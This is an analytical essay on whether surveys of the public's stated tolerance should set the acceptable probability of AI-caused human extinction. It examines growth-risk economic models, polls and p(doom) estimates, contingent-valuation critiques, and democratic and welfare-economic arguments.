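# Should the Public's Stated Risk Tolerance Set How Much AI Extinction Risk Is Acceptable?

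## What is being asked, and where the number would go

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make people far richer and longer-lived, but some of the researchers who build it think it may kill everyone. If both are possible, somebody has to decide how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for those benefits. A few economists have built models to calculate the largest acceptable chance, and pollsters have begun to ask ordinary people much the same question.

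One simple procedure would be to ask many people for the highest extinction risk they would accept, combine their answers into one figure, and make that figure the limit. AI development would go ahead while the risk stayed under the limit and stop when the risk went over it. People disagree about whether such a figure should settle how much risk is acceptable, partly because of confusion about what it measures.

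Extinction risk means the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Forecasters and pollsters often ask about "catastrophic risk" instead, a looser term that usually covers events most people would survive.

### An estimate is not a tolerance

An engineer can estimate, well or badly, the chance that a dam will fail next year. The town downstream also has to decide what chance of failure it will accept, and it can't determine that by inspecting the dam.

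AI has the same three quantities: the actual chance of extinction, which nobody knows; people's estimates of that chance, which AI researchers call p(doom); and the tolerance, which is the chance at which we ought to stop.

Estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole range from zero to one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. Larger groups tend to give lower numbers. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attribute about three of those five percentage points to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe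 that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

All of these are forecasts, and a forecast doesn't show how much risk a person would accept. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may want to stop at 1% or may be content to carry on up to 20%. Forecasts are especially easy to mistake for tolerance when comparing groups. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave it a 35% chance and the median expert 62%. The public thinks such an event is less likely than the experts do, but that doesn't mean the public would accept a higher risk.

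People's actions are also a poor guide to their risk tolerance. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews and kept building. This could reflect an enormous tolerance for risk, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones offered a different explanation in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025). He suggested that each lab head expects several rivals to race on if they stop, so the danger would remain. Someone who thinks like this may find a 1% risk intolerable and build anyway.

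A *stated tolerance* is the highest probability of a catastrophe that a person says they would accept in return for a named benefit. The definition includes the benefit because a person can consistently accept a two per cent risk for a cure for cancer and refuse the same risk for a better chatbot. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the acceptable level of risk the "Faust parameter". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, identified it with the quantity that Jones's economic model calculates.

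### How a growth-risk model produces a limit

A growth-risk model is an economic model that weighs faster growth from AI against a chance of extinction. Jones published the leading example in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and explained how it works in an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones called the underlying problem the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated the chance and reported that it was very small. Jones asks how small it had to be for the test to be acceptable.

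There are two options. Without AI, life goes on much as before, and the wellbeing of everyone now and later adds up to some total, U₀. With AI, there is a probability δ that everyone dies at once, and Jones counts the wellbeing after that as zero. Otherwise everyone survives into a richer world with a larger total, U₁. The expected value of going ahead is therefore (1 − δ)U₁, and going ahead is the better choice as long as

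(1 − δ)U₁ ≥ U₀.

The two sides are equal when δ reaches

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

This δ* is the *cut-off risk*, the extinction probability at which the model switches from "proceed" to "stop".

Suppose the future without AI is worth 100, the future with a safe AI is worth 125, and extinction is worth 0. The cut-off risk is then 1 − 100/125, or 20%. Going ahead has an expected value of 112.5 at a 10% risk, which is better than 100, but only 87.5 at a 30% risk. Calculating the cut-off doesn't require an estimate of the actual chance of extinction, which is needed only afterwards, to compare with the cut-off.

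The answer now depends on how much better U₁ is than U₀, which is not the same as how much richer it is, because doubling consumption does not double wellbeing. Economists describe how fast extra consumption loses its value with a number, γ, called the curvature of utility, or risk aversion. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much, so in both cases wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

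Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how close people already are to the ceiling. This value is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. At γ = 2, a year of present American life is then worth 6 units of wellbeing and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, so economic growth can add at most one unit to a year of life.

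Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He gives each year 2% less weight than the one before, half of this for impatience (net of births) and half because 1% of people die each year. At γ = 2, the future without AI is then worth 325 units for each person now alive, and the future with AI (U₁) is worth 341.7. The cut-off risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. An instant leap to infinite consumption, which Jones includes as the extreme case, raises U₁ only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

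If AI also halves the death rate, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. More people are then alive at every later date, which raises U₁ to 458 and the cut-off to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are in the same units as the lives at risk, whereas the benefit of more consumption is capped. Even without growth, if a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, total wellbeing doubles. A planner who simply adds up wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

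Jones's cut-off risks vary with γ as follows:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones also tried a simpler version in which society chooses how many years to run the AI, with a fixed risk of extinction each year. Jones used yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and describes both as "completely made up". With log utility and a 1% yearly risk, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes society 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2 and the same yearly risk, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when society is 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a 2% yearly risk, the best plan is never to start, at every value of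 γ in the exercise.

### What growth data cannot settle

Some inputs to these calculations are unknown facts that are hard to estimate, such as how much AI will speed up growth, how many diseases it will cure, and when. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks which resist automation will delay the large gains but may bring some of the dangers forward. If so, a model in which growth and danger arrive together would make the gamble look better than it is. Still, evidence could in principle settle these questions.

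Other inputs are *normative inputs*, which are value judgements that somebody puts into the model rather than factual estimates. The weight on the future is one, because no growth statistic can show how much a life in the year 2300 should count. In the case of infinite consumption at γ = 2, lowering the discount rate makes later generations count for more. If AI does nothing for mortality, this change lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more would be lost in an extinction. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because there are now so many long lives to gain.

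A less obvious judgement is the level of consumption at which life would be no better than death. Growiec and Prettner use a formula very like Jones's, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, and find tolerable risks of about 45% at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. (Their text mistakenly gives the middle figure as 0.0028%; their table has 0.28%.) At a curvature of 2, their limit is about four thousand times stricter than Jones's 4.9%. Faster growth can't explain the difference, because it raises the limit.

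Almost the whole gap comes from the zero point, the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. Jones's calibration at γ = 2 implies that this is about a seventh of present American consumption, while Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that it is about 1/47,000 of present consumption. On their figures, people today already have nearly all the wellbeing that consumption can bring, so AI could add very little. Putting Jones's zero point into Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a tolerable risk of about 8%. Two papers can therefore use the same equation and curvature and still differ by a factor of thousands because of the zero point, which neither a growth forecast nor a safety test could determine.

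Curvature looks more like a fact because economists estimate it from behaviour, but their estimates are of how people feel about ups and downs in their own consumption. Growiec and Prettner concede that it is not obvious that the same number applies to humanity's willingness to accept extinction, and call the subject "uncharted territory". Jones similarly admits that the model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, and that many people feel the two are not equivalent at all.

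The calculation also requires choosing whose curvature to use. Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble than rich people. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner think that a handful of political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision in practice, and that these people seem unusually unafraid of existential risk.

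A planner who knew everyone's preferences would still have to choose how to combine them. The planner could maximise total wellbeing, average wellbeing or the wellbeing of the worst-off person, and Growiec and Prettner show that a powerful AI would produce very different worlds depending on which of these it pursued. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls growth-risk models indispensable, but objects more broadly that consumption, aggregate utility and survival leave much of a good life unspecified.

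Jones chose among the curvatures partly by introspection. Log utility is a standard assumption in economics, and in the simple model it implies taking the one-in-three gamble. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones concluded that log utility must be wrong because "there's no way I would take a one in three chance." The working paper likewise shows that at γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. So Jones's own stated tolerance overrode the model. A moment later in the talk, the model led Jones to question that tolerance. Having started out as perhaps "a half a percent person", Jones considered the halved death rate and wondered whether 25% might be right after all.

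If one economist's gut feeling can help to choose γ, it is fair to ask why nobody else's should, and this makes a survey figure look attractive. The formula needs a judgement about how bad extinction is relative to how good growth is. It already reflects ordinary people's preferences indirectly, through what they pay to avoid small risks of death. A survey would measure those preferences directly. Jones (2025) asks a room of economists a question that a pollster could use: "What risk are you willing to take: 1%? 10%?" The question appears in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a set of slides mainly about spending on safety.

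A figure from the public might replace the cut-off risk, or it might help to choose γ. For instance, with 10% growth and no medical gains, a public answer of 5% would correspond to a γ of about 2. Jones proposes neither use, and cautions in the SIEPR article that the results are not prescriptive. They are still reaching policymakers, including the Australian minister Andrew Leigh, who drew on Jones and on Growiec and Prettner in a May 2026 public lecture, available as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

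People who agree that someone must make the judgement disagree about who should. Some hold that the public's tolerance should decide, because the public would enjoy the benefits and run the risk. Others hold that consent is required, so no majority may accept a risk of death on behalf of those who refuse it. Others hold that future people must count, although pollsters cannot reach them and, as Leigh observes, they cannot vote. Still others would let informed or expert judgement decide, and would give an answer weight only if the person understood what the question involved.

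## What people say when asked how much AI risk they would accept

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which covered 933 Australians, is the most direct attempt to put a question like Jones's to ordinary people. Ready Research and The University of Queensland designed an earlier round in 2024 to produce "evidence for action" on AI safety, so the survey is meant to support action as well as measure opinion. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, uses the 2025 results to argue for AI-specific regulation.

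Three of the results bear on how much risk people would put up with:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

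Only the last of these is close to a stated tolerance, because it sets a probability against a named benefit. If half the respondents refuse 1%, the median tolerance is around 1%. The result doesn't show how much more than 1% the other half would accept, so nobody can calculate a mean from it.

It is also unclear what outcome respondents were refusing to risk. Noetel illustrates "catastrophic" with biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats that nobody has thought of yet, but gives no death toll. Some respondents may have pictured a terrible pandemic and others the end of humanity. The 1% is therefore a tolerance for catastrophe, and people's tolerance for extinction may well be lower.

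These people turned down a very good bet, according to a growth-risk model. For example, a 40-year-old might expect to live another 40 years, care only about their own lifespan and value every year equally. Twenty extra years would raise their remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, so the formula gives a cut-off risk of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This leaves out any benefit from solving climate change and assumes that the catastrophe would certainly kill them.

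The half of respondents who refused a risk more than thirty times smaller may have been thinking of their children, or of everyone else. They may have doubted that AI would deliver the 20 years, which is an opinion about the facts and not a preference about risk. Or they may have objected to taking such a gamble at all. A policymaker would want to treat these reasons differently, but they all lead to the same survey answer.

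The delay question is easier to answer, but its answers are harder to turn into a limit on acceptable risk. Someone who would tolerate a 20% risk could still sensibly wait 10 years to cut it from 5% to 0.5%. Someone who would tolerate no risk at all would also choose the delay, because it is safer. So the 80% is the share of Australians who think that cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points is worth a decade without advanced AI, not the share whose tolerance is below 5%. Support for a 50-year delay is more surprising, because many of the adults who gave it would be dead before the benefits arrived. Those people can't have been weighing only their own gains and losses.

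### How aviation became "4,000 times" safer

Noetel's headline compares the aviation answer with expert forecasts. A commercial flight carries a 1-in-30-million risk of death, which adds up to about 150 deaths a year worldwide. Noetel writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 expected deaths a year, which matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day if each carries about 330 people.

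The article doesn't show how it converts a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 into deaths per year, but figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament come very close to its result. The tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. A 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75% chance, at the minimum toll of 800 million, adds 14 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the figure for aviation. The same calculation with the AI experts' forecasts, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, gives about 28,000 times the aviation figure.

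If Noetel's team did something like this, about two-thirds of the 600,000 comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The comparison then depends heavily on a small probability that forecasters find very hard to estimate, whereas the aviation figure comes from counting deaths.

It also mixes units. The aviation risk is per flight, and people choose how often to fly, while the AI risk covers everybody until 2100. On the superforecasters' figures, each person has about a 1-in-180 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by then. Somebody who took ten flights a year over the same 75 years would have about a 1-in-40,000 chance of dying in a crash. AI is therefore about 220 times as dangerous as flying for that person, and about 2,200 times as dangerous for somebody who flies once a year, rather than 4,000 times. A standard of "as safe as aviation" is incomplete unless it specifies the unit. Regulators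 fix the unit in advance. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Averages also don't show how the risk is distributed. Five crashes a day would be a steady loss that everyone could see and respond to. Under the AI forecasts, probably nobody dies this way, but there is a small chance that billions do.

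The direction of Noetel's conclusion still holds, because even with the more generous multiple of 220, the forecast risk is far above what 94% of the respondents said they expect.

The harder problem is that the aviation answer and the 1% answer are inconsistent. If AI may cause no more expected deaths than aviation does, about 150 a year, a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity could have a probability of at most about 1 in 70,000 by 2100. Yet only half of the respondents refused to accept a 1 in 100 risk in exchange for a stable climate and 20 more years of life. If the rest would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a risk hundreds of times higher.

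These people aren't necessarily confused. The aviation question mentions no benefit, so respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety, and many probably answered it with the AI products they already use in mind. In the other question, refusing the risk means giving something up. But a government that wanted a limit from this survey would get two, and would have to decide for itself which question was the right one to ask.

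### Polls about pace, pauses and rules

American pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI development, or about rules for it, without mentioning probabilities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Neither sponsor campaigns on AI.

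Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The think tank had little reason to hope for that result, which makes it more believable. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup didn't ask how much of that lead they would give up.

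*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Respondents could support both, and more than a third must have done so, although a pause and slow development are different policies. Respondents were evidently expressing a general wish for caution.

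One result in the same survey suggests that some people misread the questions. When asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, 66% of respondents said good and 23% said bad. Many of the 23% probably missed the "not" and meant that extinction would be bad, though some may really think extinction shouldn't count against a technology.

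The AI Policy Institute also wants stronger regulation of advanced AI, and it wrote its own questionnaire. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, most of the policy questions offered a choice between two approaches, including these three:

| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
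| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have blocked systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Support for it was 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative. Anyone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would rationally choose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Support for a ban can therefore triple without anybody changing their mind about the danger. An Australian campaign poll, reported in the Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), found something similar. The most popular option was a balance between safety and innovation, but when the pollsters removed it and offered only strict or minimal rules, 69% chose strict rules.

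These answers don't measure how much risk people would accept. One voter might think the chance of extinction is 10% and accept 5%, while another thinks it is 0.1% and would accept 0.01%. Both want AI to slow down, so a pollster would record the same answer from each, although the first tolerates 500 times as much risk as the second. A third voter may want a slowdown only to protect jobs. The closest these polls come to a limit is the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% of voters said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That sounds like a very low tolerance, but it doesn't specify how certain the demonstration must be.

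Judging from one developer, AI companies haven't asked the public what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer's safety framework a zero for public consultation and found no evidence that the company had asked.

### The same opinion on different scales

A survey that asks people how much risk they would accept needs them to answer with a percentage. There is more evidence on how people use percentages to estimate extinction risk, and it suggests they don't do this well.

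In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with answer options such as "not at all likely" and "moderately likely". Only 9% thought it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In June, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Rethink Priorities also reported in June that 66% of respondents in the earlier poll had chosen "not at all likely", but did not specify which period this referred to.

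Two-thirds of Americans seemed to think that extinction was not at all likely, and two months later half of Americans gave it a chance of 15% or more. Part of the difference comes from the time period, since 2100 was 77 years away. Some people may also think of 15% as "slightly likely". But these reasons probably don't explain the whole gap. Rethink Priorities warns that the wording and the answer options could strongly affect the results, and that respondents who give a probability may not understand what it implies.

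Yes-or-no questions give different results from questions that ask for a percentage. The polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians in October 2025 whether AI presents "a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 75% said no. Taken literally, "no" means the chance is zero. But when Rethink Priorities let Americans choose any percentage, only about 13% chose exactly zero. The countries and periods differ, but most people who say there is "no risk" probably mean that the risk is too small to worry about.

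Fewer people name AI as an extinction risk when the question doesn't mention it. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults in 2024 to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, 9% mentioned AI. YouGov changed its extinction question in 2023 because it worried that the earlier version led respondents to assume AI could end humanity. The new version listed AI beside eight other possible causes and allowed people to say that it was impossible.

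Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked one group of AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second possibility can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Describing a specific route to disaster apparently made the disaster seem more likely. Estimates can also change when people hear more about the subject, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found at Harvard.

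When a survey asks how much risk people would tolerate, the bottom of the scale matters most. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked for the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%, which is precise enough for someone who thinks the risk is 15%. A similar slider for tolerance would force anyone whose limit is one in a thousand, or one in a million, to choose between 0% and 1%, even though those two limits are very different for a regulator.

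The Australian figure has the same weakness. If people use "1%" to mean "hardly any", those who refused even 1% may have been refusing any risk at all, in which case they would have refused 0.1% just as firmly. Or they may have had a real limit below 1%. The answers don't show which, because the question stopped at 1%.

### The dispute over asking people for values

Economists have argued about surveys of this kind for decades. When something has no market price, they can infer its value from what people do (revealed preference) or ask them (stated preference). The best-known way of asking is *contingent valuation*, in which researchers describe a change, such as a cleaner lake, and ask people what they would pay for it.

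The dispute became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed Americans for the state of Alaska and estimated that the public would pay about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill, although most respondents would never visit the area. Exxon paid for research that attacked this survey method.

The most famous attack concerns *insensitivity to scope*, the tendency to value a small amount of something about as much as a large amount. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, concluded that people who answer like this are expressing approval of a good cause rather than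 a preference about birds, and would give a similar sum to almost any good cause an interviewer described. They thought better questionnaires wouldn't help, because there was no underlying value to find.

Critics also object that some people give *protest answers*, such as refusing to pay anything for a clean beach because they think the polluter should pay. They add that because nobody collects the money, people may promise more than they would hand over, which economists call *hypothetical bias*.

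All three problems could affect a question about AI risk. Approval of a good cause would explain why 94% of Australians want aviation-level safety when they can have it without having to give anything up. Only 23% of them trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so some of those who refused a 1% risk may have been protesting against the companies. Analysts often remove protest answers before calculating an average, but here that would remove the people who reject the trade in principle and make the public seem more tolerant of risk. Hypothetical bias could make people seem either less or more tolerant than they are, since they can easily offer to wait 50 years for a cure when nobody they love is ill, or accept a small chance of extinction when they are only filling in an online form.

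NOAA, the US agency responsible for the oceans, asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could use contingent valuation. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good survey could produce estimates reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, but it set demanding conditions. Researchers should draw a random sample and preferably interview people face to face. They should describe the policy accurately, remind people what it would cost them, and ask for a yes-or-no vote on it, with the option of not answering. Afterwards they should ask why people voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if its answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage.

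Carson has defended the method ever since. Carson and colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour in 83 studies, and found that the survey values averaged 89% of the behavioural ones. That is reassuring about hypothetical bias, but the studies covered things like fishing trips, where people's behaviour gives a second estimate, and no behaviour could give one for a tolerance of extinction. In *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available* (2012), Carson argued that well-designed surveys usually pass tests of scope. Defenders also point out that the bird study described the deaths as well under 1%, under 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents may have seen little difference between them. Hausman replied to Carson in the same journal that the method had gone "from dubious to hopeless".

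The evidence on small probabilities is the most relevant to AI. James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. People should be willing to pay nearly twice as much for twice the reduction, but in most of the studies the amounts rose far less, or hardly at all. Later work by Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham found that pictures helped. People who saw the risk as dots on a page, for example, gave amounts that rose roughly in proportion to the reduction. A better explanation of the numbers can therefore reduce the insensitivity, which reflects not only people's preferences but also how the risk is presented.

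### How the AI surveys measure up

The polls with the best samples don't measure how much risk people would accept. The Associated Press and NORC used a randomly recruited panel, as the NOAA panel recommended, but asked only about pace and priorities. Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the results to correct for the imbalance. None of the three used face-to-face interviews.

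The Australian survey does better on another condition, because two of its questions require respondents to give something up. The delay question is the stronger of the two. The NOAA panel preferred asking what people would pay to avoid a harm to asking what compensation they would demand for accepting it, because compensation questions tend to produce much higher and less stable figures. Asking people to wait 10 years for a lower risk follows the format the panel preferred, with time in place of money. Asking what risk they would accept in return for longer lives is a compensation question, and so is any question that asks directly for a stated tolerance. The compensation format would be the most useful for growth-risk models, but the panel trusted it less.

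Respondents may not believe the risks stated in the question, which is a bigger problem. People can picture a cleaner beach and roughly how the government would clean it, but nobody knows whether a 10-year delay would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Respondents have to take both numbers on trust. If they think the true risks are 30% and 25%, their answers are about a different reduction in risk. Noetel does not report checking what respondents believed or asking about their reasons.

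Noetel also doesn't report a test of scope, the condition that matters most here. Support seems to have fallen as the delay grew from 10 to 50 years, so people did respond to the length of the delay, but nobody has shown that they respond to the size of the risk. We don't know whether 80% would also wait 10 years to cut the risk from 5% to 4%, or from 0.5% to 0.05%, or whether half would still refuse a 1% risk if AI offered two extra years of life, or a hundred. If the answers hardly changed, the 1% would be like the $80 for birds, a sign of strong feeling rather than a measure of how much risk people would accept.

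A better survey is possible. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed respondents pairs of proposals for regulating AI, varied the proposals' features at random and asked which they preferred. One feature was whether the rules aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Researchers could vary the chance of extinction in the same way, from one in a million to one in ten, along with the size of the benefit and the length of the delay. They could then estimate people's risk tolerance from many simple choices instead of asking for a percentage, and see whether that tolerance changes with the stakes.

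## The case for letting the public's tolerance set the limit

Even a well-designed survey would only show how much risk people say they would accept, and a government would still need a reason to treat the answer as a limit. The democratic argument is that the people who would bear a risk are entitled to decide whether to run it. The argument from welfare economics, which judges policies by how well off they leave people, is that people generally know what is good for them, so policy should trade safety against other things as they would. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong, and they sometimes support different policies.

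### The people at risk should decide

People who think motorcycles are too dangerous can choose not to ride one, but nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who objects that six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris says the heads of the top labs put the chance of everybody dying at 20% and are willing to take that risk. Sidley argues that if a system shapes billions of lives, the public has a legitimate claim to a say in how it is governed.

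The labs' technical knowledge doesn't weaken that claim, because knowing how large a risk is doesn't give anyone a special right to impose it on others. The labs also stand to profit from going ahead.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) adds a practical reason for taking the decision away from the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, object that the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival lab or government has little reason to trust the verdict. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, in which ordinary people who reflect humanity's diversity hear evidence and debate it. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*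 similarly criticises popular AI forecasts for treating the public as people to protect or mobilise, and never as people who decide.

The best-known demand for public authority is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 and reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

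The word "safely" complicates this seemingly sensible division of labour, in which scientists judge the facts and the public judges whether to go ahead. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence carried a 1% chance of extinction, someone would still have to decide whether 1% counts as safe, which is a question about tolerance. If scientists decide that, they set the limit and the public can only make it stricter. For the public's tolerance to set the limit, the public must be able to accept the 1% as well as refuse it, which is more than the signatories propose.

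The signatories also don't define "buy-in". It could mean a majority in one country, a majority of humanity, or something stronger. The lack of a definition also leaves open how to count people who are unsure. In the organisers' own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's 95% therefore counts everyone who didn't choose that option as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure.

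In the same announcement, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." That is fair criticism of the labs, but anyone who wants the public to be asked has to accept either answer. For now, campaigners can expect the answer they want. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. If voters one day chose to run a 10% risk of extinction in return for much longer lives, a consistent democrat would have to accept that too.

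Sidley wants to put AI to a vote, but admits to having "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Voters could each write down the highest extinction risk they would accept, with the median becoming law.

Elected governments can also act without any such figure. In November 2026 the mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, vetoed a ban on superintelligence that the city council had passed. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) lists the mayor's worries about enforcement, legal authority, privacy and the local economy. Voters had elected both the mayor and the council, and neither needed to know the residents' median tolerance to claim a mandate. This weakens the argument that a survey figure should decide because the public should decide. Survey respondents usually hear no campaign beforehand and have no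 reason to think their answers will bind anybody.

### What people already pay for safety

The welfare-economics argument doesn't require a public vote, because governments already estimate how much safety people want. When the US Department of Transportation considers a safety rule, it compares the cost with the value the public places on avoiding the deaths the rule would prevent.

That value comes from the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate it by finding out what a representative sample of people would pay to cut their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the average is $1,000. Ten thousand people would then together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, which is the total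 people would pay for small reductions in risk rather than a sum anyone has agreed to die for.

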